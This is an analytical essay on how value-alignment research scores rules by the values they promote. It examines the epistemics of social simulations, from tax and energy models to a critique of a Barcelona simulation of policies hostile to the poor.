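Research on value alignment, which aims to make automated systems act in accordance with human values, needs formulas for classifying rules by the values they promote. Some of these formulas make a classification a definition, and others make it a prediction. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) describes functions that directly specify whether a rule promotes a value, and by how much. It notes that researchers often use such functions but typically overlook how to formalise them. In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2022) object that this approach takes a rule's support for a value as an input without further justification. They want to assess that support empirically, by the rule's outcomes. *Learning the value systems of agents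 with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes this focus on consequences as by far the most common approach in the field.

Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, start from preferences between states of the world. They write Prf(s, s′) for how much a person prefers state s′ to state s with respect to one value, on a scale from −1 to 1. Somebody who values equality between men and women would give a positive number to a move from unequal to equal pay. To find out how well a rule aligns with the value, a program generates x random histories of l steps each under the rule, and averages the preference over all the steps:

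alignment = sum of Prf over all steps / (x·l)

Alignment depends on a person's preferences, so the same rule can promote equality for one person and harm it for another. Sierra and colleagues leave for future work the general question of how to get from the facts of a state to a preference. The dilemma about measures arises at that step.

Montes and Sierra use a simpler function, which gives every state a score from −1 (strongly opposes the value) to 1 (strongly promotes it). A rule's alignment is the average score of the final state over many runs. A policy that ruins people for nine steps and restores them at the tenth therefore scores as well as one that never harms them. Montes and Sierra mention that a designer could instead score every state along the way, and they openly give the designer "complete control on the meaning of values".

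Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, separate what a value means from how much it matters. A grounding gives each value its meaning in a particular domain by ranking the options according to how well they serve it. A value system then combines these rankings into one overall preference. In their model it does so with positive weights that add up to 1:

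overall score = w₁·(score on value 1) + … + wₘ·(score on value m)

Suppose one train scores 0.9 for speed and 0.2 for cheapness, and another scores 0.4 and 0.8. A traveller who gives speed a weight of 0.7 and cheapness 0.3 prefers the fast train, by 0.69 to 0.52. A traveller with those weights reversed prefers the cheap one, by 0.68 to 0.41. They agree about which train is faster and which is cheaper, so they share a grounding but not a value system. Two people who disagree about whether a tax is fair may disagree more deeply, because they may not share a grounding.

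### One outcome, two verdicts on fairness

Montes and Sierra's example, a tax model, shows how this can affect a result. It has 200 agents with random initial wealth, ten of whom always try to evade tax. At each step the agents pay a share of their wealth into a common fund, the fund grows by 5%, and the program pays it all back. The rates depend on which fifth of the population an agent belongs to by wealth. The program catches some evaders and fines them. A search algorithm then looks for the rates and fines that best promote a chosen value.

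Montes and Sierra score "equality" as 1 − 2G, where G is the Gini coefficient, and "fairness" as 2p − 1, where p is the share of evaders who end up in the poorest fifth. They treat these as two separate values. But in ordinary argument, people commonly call a tax system fair either because it leaves everyone about equally well off or because evaders don't profit from cheating.

The best rules for equality scored 0.95, equivalent to a Gini coefficient of 0.025, down from about 0.33 at the start. But in the sample run that Montes and Sierra show, most of the evaders became the richest people in the society. If at least six of the ten evaders were among the richest, at most four could be in the poorest fifth, so the score on the evader formula was −0.2 or lower. The same simulated society is therefore almost perfectly fair under one formula and unfair under the other. More runs would not resolve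 this, because both formulas score the same outcome.

The measured contribution of a single rule also depends on which score is used. Montes and Sierra divide the credit for each result among the rules using the Shapley value, which averages the difference a rule makes when it is added to every possible combination of the others. The fine was similar in both cases, 61% under the best rules for equality and 56% under the best rules for punishing evaders, but it contributed 0.01 to equality and 0.42 to the evader score. An expert who said beforehand that fining evaders promotes fairness would find strong agreement in the evader score and almost none in the equality score.

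The evader formula also gives a high fairness score, 0.93, to rules that keep honest agents poor. The rules that maximise it tax the two richest fifths at 72% and 66%, because uncaught evaders gather there, and return only 2% of the fund to the poorest fifth, so that evaders who fall into it stay there. At most ten of the 40 agents in the poorest fifth can be evaders, so at least 30 honest agents are stuck there too.

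### Learning what values mean from people

If the designer's formula can decide the verdict, an obvious remedy is to get the formula from the people whose values are at stake, but modellers do not always try. In *Modelling Values in Social, Technical, and Ecological Systems*, Melnyk, Edmonds and colleagues (2024) introduce eight papers on values in agent-based models and list no empirical data on values for four of them. They urge modellers to state their assumptions.

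Asking people is not straightforward either. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, warn that questionnaires often produce incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match what people do. They prefer to infer values from people's choices and the reasons they give, and then have people reflect on the result and discuss it with others. Their method identifies which values matter in a context, estimates how each person ranks them, and then combines the rankings. Even if all three steps succeed, people may still mean different things by "fair".

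In their 2025 paper, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tried to learn meanings and weights together. They used data on 388 Swiss rail travellers, each of whom chose between two routes nine times, and assumed that time, cost and comfort guided the choices. Their program sorted the travellers into three groups. About 262 cared almost only about comfort, 88 mainly about time and 38 mainly about cost. The program did not use the purpose of the trips, but business travellers were more than twice as common in the time group as in the whole sample, and shoppers almost twice as common in the cost group. This is some evidence that the weights reflect real differences between people.

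But the researchers supplied the meanings of the values. They defined a route as more comfortable if it has fewer changes and more frequent trains. The program reproduced their definitions with a perfect score, which shows that it learned what the researchers meant by comfort, not what the travellers meant. In 28% of cases, one route had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains, so the researchers let the program determine which was more comfortable. When they allowed only one group, comfort received almost all the weight, and they suspect this was because the program could adjust the meaning of comfort in those cases. The large comfort group may have the same cause, since comfort was the only value whose meaning could be adjusted to fit the choices.

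*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier method to sequences of actions. Each agent judges which of two sequences better serves each value and, separately, which it prefers overall. Such judgments are the right kind of data for learning a grounding, but so far only simulated agents have supplied them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues programmed firefighters and drivers with known values and tested whether the method could recover them. The learned meanings matched 95% to 97% of the firefighters' comparisons and 75% to 89% of the drivers', depending on the value. The method can therefore recover meanings that somebody has programmed in, which is a necessary test but provides no evidence of what real people mean by those values.

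It also assumes a near-consensus on what each value means, and the researchers give medicine as an example of a field with one. They concede in their 2025 paper that the assumption may fail in multicultural societies. The assumption is least safe for words like "fair" and "discriminatory", because people are often arguing about what those words mean.

### Connecting a survey to a simulation

*Subjective-objective policy making approach* (Owa, Miyakoshi and Kato, 2023) used a survey of residents to choose between simulated policies. In Takaharu, a Japanese town of about 10,000 people, 483 households returned a questionnaire. The researchers used the 421 complete responses to estimate how well-being varies with eight other answers, including health, trust in neighbours and feeling well off. They also simulated 20,000 combinations of solar panels, small hydroelectric plants and batteries, and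 recorded for each the cost to residents, the share of renewable energy and how much money circulates locally.

The survey supplied the weights, but the researchers still had to connect the simulated numbers to the residents' answers, so they invented three types of resident. The first cares only about the price of electricity. The second also takes pride in renewable energy and grows richer as money circulates locally. The third also trusts the neighbours more as renewable energy and local spending increase, but feels less attached to the district. The best policy is different for each type, and costs 2.9, 10.2 and 17.0 million yen respectively.

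Much of the result comes from these invented links. Under the best policy, the formula multiplies average trust by about 3.3 for the resident who gains trust. The published totals imply that average trust was already about 0.6 or 0.7 on a scale that ends at 1, so the policy would raise it to about 2, which is impossible. Owa and colleagues conclude that people in towns like Takaharu have a high preference for renewable energy, but in their regression neither of the two questions about environmentally friendly behaviour had a detectable relation to well-being. The survey is evidence about which answers go together in Takaharu. It doesn't test whether a hydroelectric plant would make residents trust one another, and the researchers answered that question by assumption.

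## Can a simulation reveal anything that its assumptions do not contain?

A general objection to the Takaharu result is that a program only derives what its rules and inputs imply. Modellers who had the rules and inputs therefore already had the result, at least implicitly, and learned nothing new about the world by running the program.

In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), the social scientist Herbert Simon agreed that a simulation is only as good as its assumptions and that a computer does only what it is programmed to do. He still thought that simulations could teach people things they did not know.

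### Simulations as arguments

Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, explains how this is possible by treating each run of a simulation as an argument carried out by machine. His example is a piece of gum that hangs from the ceiling by a thread while somebody pushes it back and forth. Physics supplies an equation for the motion, but for some settings no formula solves it, so a computer works forward in small steps of time. Written out as an argument, slightly simplified, the run looks like this:

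1. At the start, the thread hangs at a certain angle.
2. At the start, the angle is changing at a certain speed.
3. At each step, the new angle is the old angle plus the speed times the length of the step.
4. At each step, the new speed is the old speed plus the acceleration times the length of the step. Gravity, friction and the pushing determine the acceleration.
5. Therefore, at these later times, the angle and the speed have approximately these values.

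The conclusion is approximate because computers round numbers. Given enough time, a person could in principle work it out by hand. Unlike an experimenter, who would learn about the gum by watching it, someone running the simulation watches only a computer.

A simulation of fines fits the same pattern. Its premises state how much money each agent has, whom the police fine and what agents do after a fine, and its conclusion states how wealth is distributed some years later. Beisbart's paper covers only programs without random numbers, but he and John Norton argued in the same year that simulations with random numbers are also inferences.

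Strictly speaking, a simulation shows only that its conclusion holds if its premises do. Beisbart points out that scientists often leave out the premises they consider uncontroversial and report only the conclusion. This does no harm in the gum example, because nobody disputes gravity. But if modellers and specialists share a belief about policing, they will consider that uncontroversial too. "The simulation shows that the fine increases inequality" may then be short for "The fine increases inequality if the police fine only people who have almost nothing".

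People can still learn from an argument, because nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. Anyone who can multiply can work out whether 8,051 is prime, but few people know that it is 83 × 97. If the conclusion of a valid argument turns out to be false, people also learn that at least one premise is false, and it may be the one that came from the expert.

### Opaque thought experiments

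Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock (2000), in *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments*, reach a similar position from research on artificial life, which uses programs to study evolving populations. A thought experiment can change someone's mind without any new observation. Galileo asked what would happen if heavy stones fell faster than light ones and somebody tied a light stone to a heavy one. The light stone should slow the heavy one down, but the two together weigh more, so they should fall faster than the heavy stone alone. This shows that the belief leads to a contradiction, without anyone having to drop a stone.

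Anyone can follow the steps of Galileo's thought experiment. A simulation's results also follow from its premises, but not in an obvious way, which is why Di Paolo and colleagues call simulations opaque. After a run, the modellers may not know why they got the result. To find out, they have to experiment on their own program, for example by switching off one rule at a time.

Opacity can also hide circularity. If a programmer makes every fined agent lose its job, and this rule is buried in thousands of lines of code, the resulting rise in the city's wealth inequality may look like a discovery even to the programmer. A surprising result may therefore still depend on the expert's opinion.

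A simulation's output may not even follow from its stated premises. Imbert (2019), in *The Multidimensional Epistemology of Computer Simulations*, stresses that the value of a result depends both on what goes into the program and on whether the computer carries out the inference correctly. His examples of errors range from physical interference that changes a single bit to software that doesn't do what its users believe it does.

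### Schelling's chessboard

The most famous social simulation, which the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1971, shows that simple rules can have consequences few people would guess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* describes how it works. Agents from two groups live on a chessboard, at most one to a square. An agent is happy if at least a certain share of its neighbours belong to its own group. Happy agents stay where they are, and unhappy agents move to free squares. When agents strongly prefer their own group, the board quickly becomes segregated, as one would expect. But an initially mixed board also becomes segregated when the preference is mild.

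A mixed board can stay mixed even when every agent has a mild preference for neighbours like itself. Suppose each agent wants at least a third of its neighbours to be from its own group, and the two groups fill the board in a chequerboard pattern. An agent in the middle shares its group with four of its eight neighbours, an agent at an edge with two of five, and an agent in a corner with one of three. All of these shares meet the threshold, so no agent moves.

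Now suppose that some agents leave the board at random. If an agent in the middle loses two neighbours from its own group, two of the remaining six are like itself, which is just enough for it to stay. If it loses three, only one of the remaining five is, so it moves. Its old neighbours from the same group then have one fewer neighbour like themselves, and some agents near its new square have one more neighbour from the other group. Either change can make another agent move, so one move can set off many more. The moves tend to stop only when the agents live in clusters, although no agent was given a preference for a segregated board.

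A program that sends one group to the left half of the board and the other to the right also produces a segregated board, but anyone can see why from one line of code. The final boards may look much the same in both cases, so the output doesn't show whether anyone has learned anything from the program.

Schelling's model shows that a city can be segregated even if its residents don't want segregation. It does not show how any real city became segregated, since discriminatory laws, house prices or violence could produce the same pattern. The encyclopedia leaves open whether reproducing a pattern explains it or only provides a possible explanation. Even before collecting new data, an official who expects mixed districts to stay mixed once strong prejudice has gone has reason to reconsider. But predicting whether a particular district will stay mixed requires data on how its residents choose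 their homes.

### What can a derived result do to a classification?

A result that obviously follows from a simulation's rules can only repeat the expert's classification. For example, the Gini coefficient rises when a program takes money from the poorest agents.

A surprising result can expose an inconsistency in what the expert believes, even when the simulation's assumptions imply that result. Suppose ten people each earn one coin a day, and a training scheme moves them, one at a time, into jobs that pay four coins a day. Nobody loses anything. An expert classifies the scheme as promoting equality and accepts the Gini coefficient of earnings as the measure of equality.

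| People in better jobs | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0 |

Inequality rises until three people have moved and then falls, but it returns to its original level only when everybody has a better job. A scheme with money for three places therefore makes this group much more unequal. The economist Simon Kuznets used similar arithmetic in 1955 to study how inequality changes when people leave farms for better-paid work in cities.

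The expert believed that helping poor people at nobody's expense always promotes equality, and also that equality means a low Gini coefficient. Arithmetic shows that these beliefs cannot both be true, without any facts about a real labour market, but it does not determine which one the expert should give up. The expert could reasonably keep the first belief and replace the Gini coefficient with another measure, such as the number of people who earn only one coin.

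Other results depend on facts that the model does not supply. The trainees may take jobs that others in the group of ten would otherwise have found. If that is true of every job, inequality will be the same with the scheme as without it. The modellers have to enter a figure for how often this happens, and running the program again will not provide one. If they enter zero because the expert believes that the scheme creates new jobs, the simulation does not test that belief.

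Edmonds (2010), in *Bootstrapping Knowledge About Social Phenomena Using Simulation Models*, notes that any simulation of a social phenomenon must include many assumptions that evidence doesn't directly support. A surprising result can depend on these assumptions as much as an obvious one can. Modellers can reduce the problem by trying every plausible value for a missing fact. The exact figure doesn't matter for the verdict if the scheme increases inequality at every value. But if the verdict changes within that range, the classification depends on a fact that somebody still has to find out.

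### Trusting the program because of its answers

Modellers often trust a simulation because it gives answers they think are right. This reasoning is circular if they think the answers are right only because the simulation gave them.

The sociologist Harry Collins called a similar problem in laboratories the "experimenter's regress". In the 1970s, physicists disagreed about whether Joseph Weber had detected gravitational waves. A good detector would pick up the waves if there were any, but the physicists were still trying to find out whether there were.

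The reasoning is circular only if the expected answer is the only sign that a technique works. Weber's critics could check a detector's sensitivity by feeding it pulses of known energy. Similarly, modellers can test a program on a problem with a known answer. For example, Beisbart's gum moves like a textbook pendulum when there is no pushing or friction and the swings are very small, so a simple formula gives the correct result. Modellers can also shorten the time steps and check that the output converges.

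These checks have limits. Weber objected that real gravitational waves might not resemble the test pulses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often use simulations precisely where no known solution is available. A program can also solve its equations correctly when the equations themselves are wrong.

The encyclopedia describes how simulation methods can earn trust through long use, much as laboratory instruments do. That is reassuring for weather models, because forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, but nobody can check so directly whether a fine was discriminatory.

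A policy team may instead ask whether its experts find the output plausible. The team then trusts the program because its output matches the experts' views, and the experts take that output as confirmation because the team trusts the program. To break this circle, the team has to check the program against something other than the experts' opinion, such as how many fines go unpaid.

A simulation may pass a test that has little bearing on the verdict. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Wendy Parker also asks whether a simulation would probably have given a different result if the hypothesis were false. She complains that many evaluations only compare the output with observed data and hardly discuss what the match shows about any specific hypothesis. A program might reproduce a city's present distribution of wealth exactly and still be useless for predicting how a new fine would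 change it.

### Arnold's case for empirical validation

Arnold (2018), in *Validation of Computer Simulations from a Kuhnian Perspective*, argues that simulations, like theories, "need to be validated empirically, but they cannot provide empirical validation". In a proper experiment, scientists work on a real instance of what they want to study, whereas a program only represents it. If modellers have built a theory's laws into a program, the program's output cannot test those laws. Arnold uses "validation" to mean any comparison of theoretical assumptions with empirical findings, including a historian's check of an interpretation against the sources.

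Arnold cites a survey of articles on agent-based models, 65% of which had not properly validated their models. He partly blames famous examples that others copy. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, describes tournaments between programs that repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with each other. According to Arnold, by the mid-1990s the tournaments had failed completely as an empirical model of how cooperation evolves, but researchers kept using them as a template.

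The philosopher Emily Parke rejects the idea that experiments in general support stronger inferences than simulations, or that only experiments can really surprise us. She thinks it depends on the context. This is a fair reason not to rank studies by their label, since a poorly chosen experiment may be less informative than a simulation based on good data. But it doesn't justify testing an expert's opinion with a simulation whose crucial rule came from that expert.

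Arnold allows an exception for thought experiments. The training scheme shows why he should, because the calculation exposes a conflict between two beliefs without any data. He also accepts that an unvalidated model can give researchers a useful vocabulary. His example is the "garbage can" model of how organisations make decisions, which researchers apply in case studies even when they ignore its simulated results. Neither exception covers the claim that a fine increases inequality in Barcelona, because that claim is about a particular place.

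Policy models create a further difficulty, because their predictions cannot be compared with data until a government introduces the policy. Petra Ahrweiler and Nigel Gilbert propose that a model's users should decide what counts as the real world for the comparison. Arnold worries that an administration may be more interested in seeing its procedures vindicated than in an unbiased assessment. He suggests that a policy simulation is valid enough if it leads to better-grounded decisions than officials would make without it. But nobody can tell whether a decision is better grounded without already knowing whether the simulation is any good, so this standard leads back to the regress.

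### Is prior judgement always a fault?

Somebody has to decide what a simulation includes, so prior opinion influences even good simulations. In hermeneutics, the philosophical study of understanding and interpretation, Hans-Georg Gadamer held that people can understand something new only by starting from judgements they already have. He called these judgements prejudices, but did not mean that they were necessarily bad.

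Kleindorfer, O'Neill and Ganeshan (1998), in *Validation in Simulation*, drew on Gadamer's hermeneutics to argue that modellers may defend a model by any reasonable means, as long as they take responsibility for making the case. They compared the process to a trial, in which a jury convicts without absolute proof. Saam (2019), in *Understanding Simulation Validation*, calls this use of hermeneutics "rather fruitless". A hydrologist validates a groundwater model by comparing its results with observations and allowing for errors in both, and reflecting on the history of the concept of water would not help with that.

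Saam therefore disagrees with Arnold less than one might expect, because Saam does not intend hermeneutics to replace the hydrologist's data. Saam uses it to examine how scientists validate models and to separate legitimate prejudgements from those they should overcome. One example is a 1994 argument that nobody can validate models of the Earth's systems, which became a common assumption in climate science. This assumption made researchers wary of the word "validation", but it also led them to test their models much harder. Saam suggests they may now be able to give it up.

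But Saam provides no test for telling legitimate prejudgements from illegitimate ones, and a policy team needs one. A useful test is whether a prejudgement only influences which question the modellers ask or also determines part of the answer. The belief that rough sleepers matter is a good reason to simulate how a fine affects them, and it leaves the result open. If the modellers build in the assumption that nobody ever avoids a fine by moving to a shelter, they have determined part of the result before running the simulation.

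Gadamer's own model of understanding also fits simulation badly. Readers of a novel start with a guess about the whole, use it to interpret each chapter, and revise it as they read. This "hermeneutic circle" is harmless because somebody else wrote the novel, so the text can conflict with the reader's guess. Modellers write their own programs, so although they can discover mistakes through consequences they did not foresee or data they did not choose to fit their expectations, they will not discover them through the rules they wrote to match their beliefs. Saam agrees that studying simulation results involves a kind of circle but denies, for different reasons, that it is the hermeneutic one.

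Saam recommends dialogue between disciplines to uncover hidden prejudgements. This works only if the participants' prejudgements differ. Lawyers, charity workers and programmers may all believe that a fined rough sleeper has nowhere else to go. Saam also reports Jürgen Habermas's objection that Gadamer's approach overlooks domination because it relies on tradition and authority, which can themselves be sources of domination. Rough sleepers have little authority and rarely attend modelling meetings. If the team asked them what they did after their last fine, their answers could contradict both the experts and the program.

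## What did the Barcelona simulation of policies against the poor show?

The Barcelona simulation's results match the specialists' judgements of the rules as groups, but apparently not of every rule individually. The three rules that the specialists considered aporophobic, or hostile to the poor, together raised the Gini coefficient of wealth by 20.8%, while the three they considered benign together lowered it by 18.8%. But two of the six rules seem to account for most of the difference between the groups, and two of the three benign rules appeared to make inequality slightly worse when the modellers tested them alone.

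### How the simulated city works

Aguilera and colleagues placed 100 agents on a ten-by-ten grid, with workplaces, schools, hospitals and leisure spots in random positions. They drew the agents' age, gender, income and rent from statistics for four districts of Barcelona, and used data from charities for people missing from the city's records. Each run simulated four months in 2,880 one-hour steps.

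The agents act on needs such as food, shelter, financial security and friendship. Each need has a satisfaction level between 0 and 1, which shrinks every hour until the agent does something about it. The urgency of a need is 1 minus its satisfaction. An agent gives each available action a score and chooses the action with the highest:

score = sum over all needs of (expected satisfaction × urgency × importance)

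Suppose a homeless agent's satisfaction is 0.2 for food and 0.6 for shelter, so the urgencies are 0.8 and 0.4, and both needs have an importance of 1. The grocery has an expected satisfaction of 1 for food and 0 for shelter, so it scores 0.8. A reception centre has an expected satisfaction of 0.5 for each need, so it scores 0.6. The agent goes to the grocery if it can pay. The program then adds half the expected satisfaction, which raises food satisfaction to 0.7. If we ignore the hourly decline, the grocery now scores 0.3 and the reception centre 0.35, so the agent goes to the reception centre next.

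Agents make such choices only from 5 pm. Before that, those with jobs have to work, and at night everybody has to sleep. The score also has no term for penalties, so a fine gives agents no reason to avoid sleeping on the street. The model therefore can't show whether such a fine deters people from sleeping rough, as its supporters would usually say it does.

The modellers also had to choose the numbers for the decline, importance and expected satisfaction of each need. They adjusted these numbers in preliminary trials, separately for employed, unemployed, retired and homeless agents, until the agents' wealth, actions and needs looked typical. They report no comparison with records of how people in Barcelona spend their evenings or their money.

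### The six rules as coded

The published table of rules gives a simplified version of the code:

| Specialists' tag | Rule | Who it applies to | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Unemployment benefit | Unemployed agents, after a month | Adds 700 to wealth |
| Benign | Minimum income | Agents with wealth of 0 or less, after a month | Adds 735 to wealth |
| Benign | Housing | Homeless agents, after a month | Provides a home and changes the agent's status to unemployed |
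| Hostile | Fine | Agents who sleep on the street or steal food, with wealth of 0 or more | Subtracts 500 from wealth |
| Hostile | Prison | Agents who do the same, with wealth of 0 or less | Sends the agent to prison and adds 500 to its debt |
| Hostile | Eviction | Agents with wealth of 0 or less, after a month | Removes the home |

Some of these rules differ from the laws behind them. The written description of the unemployment benefit requires people to have paid contributions, but the code checks only whether the agent is unemployed. Montes and colleagues had noted in their earlier design that applicants for the minimum income need a home address, residency in Spain and a bank account, but the program gives it to anyone with no money. In the description of the prison rule, days in prison replace a fine that somebody cannot pay. The program imposes a debt of 500 as well as prison, which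 makes the rule harsher than described unless the debt only serves to count the days.

Two benign rules are more favourable to the poor than the law is, and one hostile rule is probably harsher. All three changes push the result towards what the team expected, though each is an ordinary simplification and nothing suggests that anyone made it to improve the result.

The prison rule converts an unpaid fine into days in prison, so legally it has no meaning without the fine. In the code, however, sleeping on the street or stealing food triggers the rule whether or not there is an unpaid fine, which lets the program apply it alone. Sixteen of the 64 combinations that the modellers ran include prison without the fine, and no real city could adopt them.

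### What the rules do by arithmetic

A direct effect is a change that the coded rule itself makes to an agent, such as subtracting a fine from its wealth. An indirect effect arises only because agents respond to the rule or to one another. As with the four people and their coins, anyone can work out the direct effects by hand, here for five people with 0, 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000:

| What happens | New holdings | Gini coefficient |
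|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 500, 1,000, 1,500, 2,000 | 0.40 |
| The poorest receives the minimum income | 500, 735, 1,000, 1,500, 2,000 | 0.26 |
| The second poorest pays the fine | 0, 0, 1,000, 1,500, 2,000 | 0.49 |
| The poorest goes to prison and owes 500 | −500, 500, 1,000, 1,500, 2,000 | 0.53 |
| Somebody gains or loses a home | 0, 500, 1,000, 1,500, 2,000 | 0.40 |

The unemployment benefit would lower the coefficient to 0.27 if the poorest person were the unemployed one. The figure for prison assumes that debt counts as negative wealth, which is unclear from the published table.

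For the three rules that move money, the direct effect alone therefore has the direction that the specialists' tags suggest. The same is true of prison if debts are counted. A specialist who calls the minimum income good for equality and a programmer who adds 735 to the wealth of people with nothing are both relying on the same fact, that the law gives money to the poor.

The Gini coefficient of wealth ignores homes, so the housing and eviction rules can change it only indirectly, for instance if a new tenant has to pay rent. These are the rules for which a simulation could add most to a calculation by hand.

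### Which rules changed inequality?

Aguilera and colleagues report how each of the six rules changed the Gini coefficient compared with a city that had none of them. For most cases, they also give the share of agents who ended up in the lowest wealth group, which they call bankruptcy.

| Rules in force | Change in Gini coefficient | Agents in the lowest wealth group |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.8% |
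| Unemployment benefit | Fell | 7.9% |
| Minimum income | About +3.5% | 26.6% |
| Housing | About +3.5% | 27.0% |
| Fine | About +3.5% | Not stated |
| Prison | +18.3% | 37% |
| Eviction | +4.7% | Not stated |
| All three benign rules | −18.8% | 7.0% |
| All three hostile rules | +20.8% | 39.3% |

Prison alone had almost as much effect as all three hostile rules together. The unemployment benefit alone cut the lowest wealth group to 7.9%, and adding the other two benign rules lowered it only to 7.0%. The difference between the two kinds of law therefore comes mostly from the unemployment benefit and prison.

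The extremes fit this reading. The lowest coefficient, 0.405, came from the three benign rules together, which implies a coefficient of about 0.50 for the city with no rules. The highest, 0.600, came from every rule except the unemployment benefit, a combination that includes a guaranteed income for people with nothing and a home for everyone who lacks one. The hostile rules alone also gave about 0.60, so neither form of help made a visible difference once the hostile rules were in force.

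The paper examines whether acting on discrimination can reduce poverty, and its starting point is the concern that redistributing wealth may be losing its effect. Yet the most effective benign rule in the simulation is a monthly payment to the unemployed, a traditional form of redistribution. The simulation doesn't separate the effects of discrimination from those of redistribution. To do that, it would need rules that treat poor people worse without taking money from them, and an outcome measure that could detect the difference.

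The simulated city also has far too many homeless people to represent Barcelona. With no rules in force, 28.3% of the lowest wealth group were homeless, or 6.7% of all agents. Aguilera, Osman and Curto (2025), in *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development*, report that 1,063 people slept rough in Barcelona in 2022. That is 0.07% of a city of about 1.6 million, roughly a hundredth of the simulated share, though the model may also count people in shelters. A model with 100 agents can't represent so small a group at its true size. In the real city, fining a thousand people who own almost nothing would hardly change the Gini coefficient, however much it harmed them.

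### Are the exceptions discoveries or faults?

The results that contradict the tags deserve the most attention, because the simulation can't have produced them by copying the tags. Paying 735 to people with nothing should, by arithmetic, reduce inequality sharply, but in the simulation inequality rose slightly and the lowest wealth group grew from 23.8% to 26.6%.

Aguilera and colleagues suggest that the housing rule affects too few agents to matter, and that the minimum income changes little because it affects all agents equally. (Their paragraph on this swaps the numbers of the two rules.) But in the code, the minimum income goes only to agents with nothing. Even a payment to everyone would lower the coefficient, from 0.40 to 0.23 in the example with five people, because equal additions shrink the relative gaps. Neither version of the payment therefore explains a rise in the coefficient.

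The 3.5% rise from 0.50 might be due to chance. It amounts to about 0.018, and the reported spread between runs is 0.018 for the lowest combination and 0.020 for the highest. Averages of ten runs vary less than single runs, and if the other combinations vary as much as these two, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.0085. The rise is about twice that, which is weak evidence of a real change. The evidence that the lowest wealth group grew is weaker still, since its growth is only about 1.4 standard errors even if every agent were independent of the others.

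Oddly, though, four rules with opposite aims had nearly the same effect. Paying people, housing them, fining them and evicting them all raised the coefficient by 3.5% to 4.7%. The four comparisons share the same ten runs without rules, so if those runs happened to come out low, all four rules would look harmful. But the shared average would have to be too low by nearly three of its own standard errors, which is unlikely. Switching on any rule might also change something in the program unrelated to the rule's content. Ten runs with a rule that does nothing would help distinguish these explanations.

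The prison rule has the largest effect of any single rule and is the hardest to explain. With it in force, 37% of all agents ended up both homeless and in the lowest wealth group, compared with 6.7% without it. The published version of the rule doesn't take away anyone's home, and the eviction rule was switched off, so it is unclear how roughly 30 more agents in every 100 lost their homes within four months.

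The agents may have been caught in a cycle in which an unemployed agent runs out of money, steals food, goes to prison, comes out homeless, sleeps on the street and goes back to prison. That would be a real indirect effect and the most interesting result in the study, since nobody would find it by working out the Gini coefficient on paper. It would also be plausible, because people in prison do lose their homes. But the result may equally come from a line of code that changes a prisoner's status to homeless and never changes it back. Aguilera and colleagues don't trace what happened to these agents, but they have published the code, so somebody else could check.

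The housing result is easier to explain. With the housing rule in force, 99.1% of the lowest wealth group were unemployed and none were homeless. The program gave people homes but left them without money. Most people would call that progress, but the Gini coefficient doesn't reflect it because it measures only how unequally wealth is distributed. The model did calculate how well each agent satisfied its need for shelter. Montes and colleagues had planned to measure poverty by needs such as housing, education and food as well as by the distribution of wealth, but the published results report only wealth.

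### Would other labels have fitted as well?

It would be unfair to say that the modellers simply wrote their conclusion into the program, because the tag on each rule appears in none of the published equations. It doesn't affect what agents choose or what a rule does to them, so swapping all six tags would change only the colours of the graphs. The modellers also published results for single rules that did not fit their hypothesis, which a team that only wanted agreement could have left out.

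The dependence is less direct. The tag and the code are both based on the same legal text, and the head of the Arrels legal team helped choose the texts. If a law takes money from people on the street, a lawyer will tag it as hostile and a programmer will write code that subtracts money from them. The tag and the code will agree even if the lawyer and programmer never consult each other, and even if the real police never collect the money.

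The small number of rules also limits how much the agreement can prove. There are 20 ways to tag three of the six rules as hostile, and at least one of them must produce the widest gap. If the tags had nothing to do with the rules' effects, each way would be equally likely, so even a perfect result would have at least a 1 in 20 probability of occurring by chance. Running the simulation more times would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't lower that minimum. Testing more rules would lower it considerably, since there are 924 ways to tag six of twelve rules as hostile.

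If only the unemployment benefit and prison matter, a match by chance is more likely. A random choice of tags puts the benefit on the benign side and prison on the hostile side in 6 of the 20 cases (30%).

Aguilera and colleagues plot all 64 combinations of the rules, and the coefficient generally rises with the share of hostile rules. But the combinations all come from the same six rules, each of which appears in half of them, so two rules could produce this rise on their own. Suppose that the benefit lowers the coefficient by 0.09 from 0.50, prison raises it by 0.09, and the other four rules have no effect. The average coefficient would then be 0.45 for combinations with only benign rules, 0.50 for evenly mixed ones and 0.55 for those with only hostile rules.

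In the results for single rules, the coefficient rose with all three hostile rules and two of the three benign ones. If these were reliable rates, a simulated rise would be 1.5 times as likely for a hostile rule as for a benign one. It would then raise the probability that a specialist's verdict of hostility is correct from 0.80 to 0.86. Six rules are far too few to estimate these rates, and the calculation takes the specialists' tags as the truth. Still, since five of the six rules increased inequality in the simulation, an increase is only weak evidence that a rule is hostile.

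### How the question narrowed

The project was broader at first. In *A norm optimisation approach to SDGs*, Curto, Montes and colleagues (2022) proposed to treat aporophobia as an attitude that agents hold, which would influence the rules they are willing to accept. They argued that policies to help the poor fail because people who blame the poor for their poverty reject those policies. The team planned its own survey to measure how common the attitude is, and also planned to ask people whether they would accept the rules the simulation recommended.

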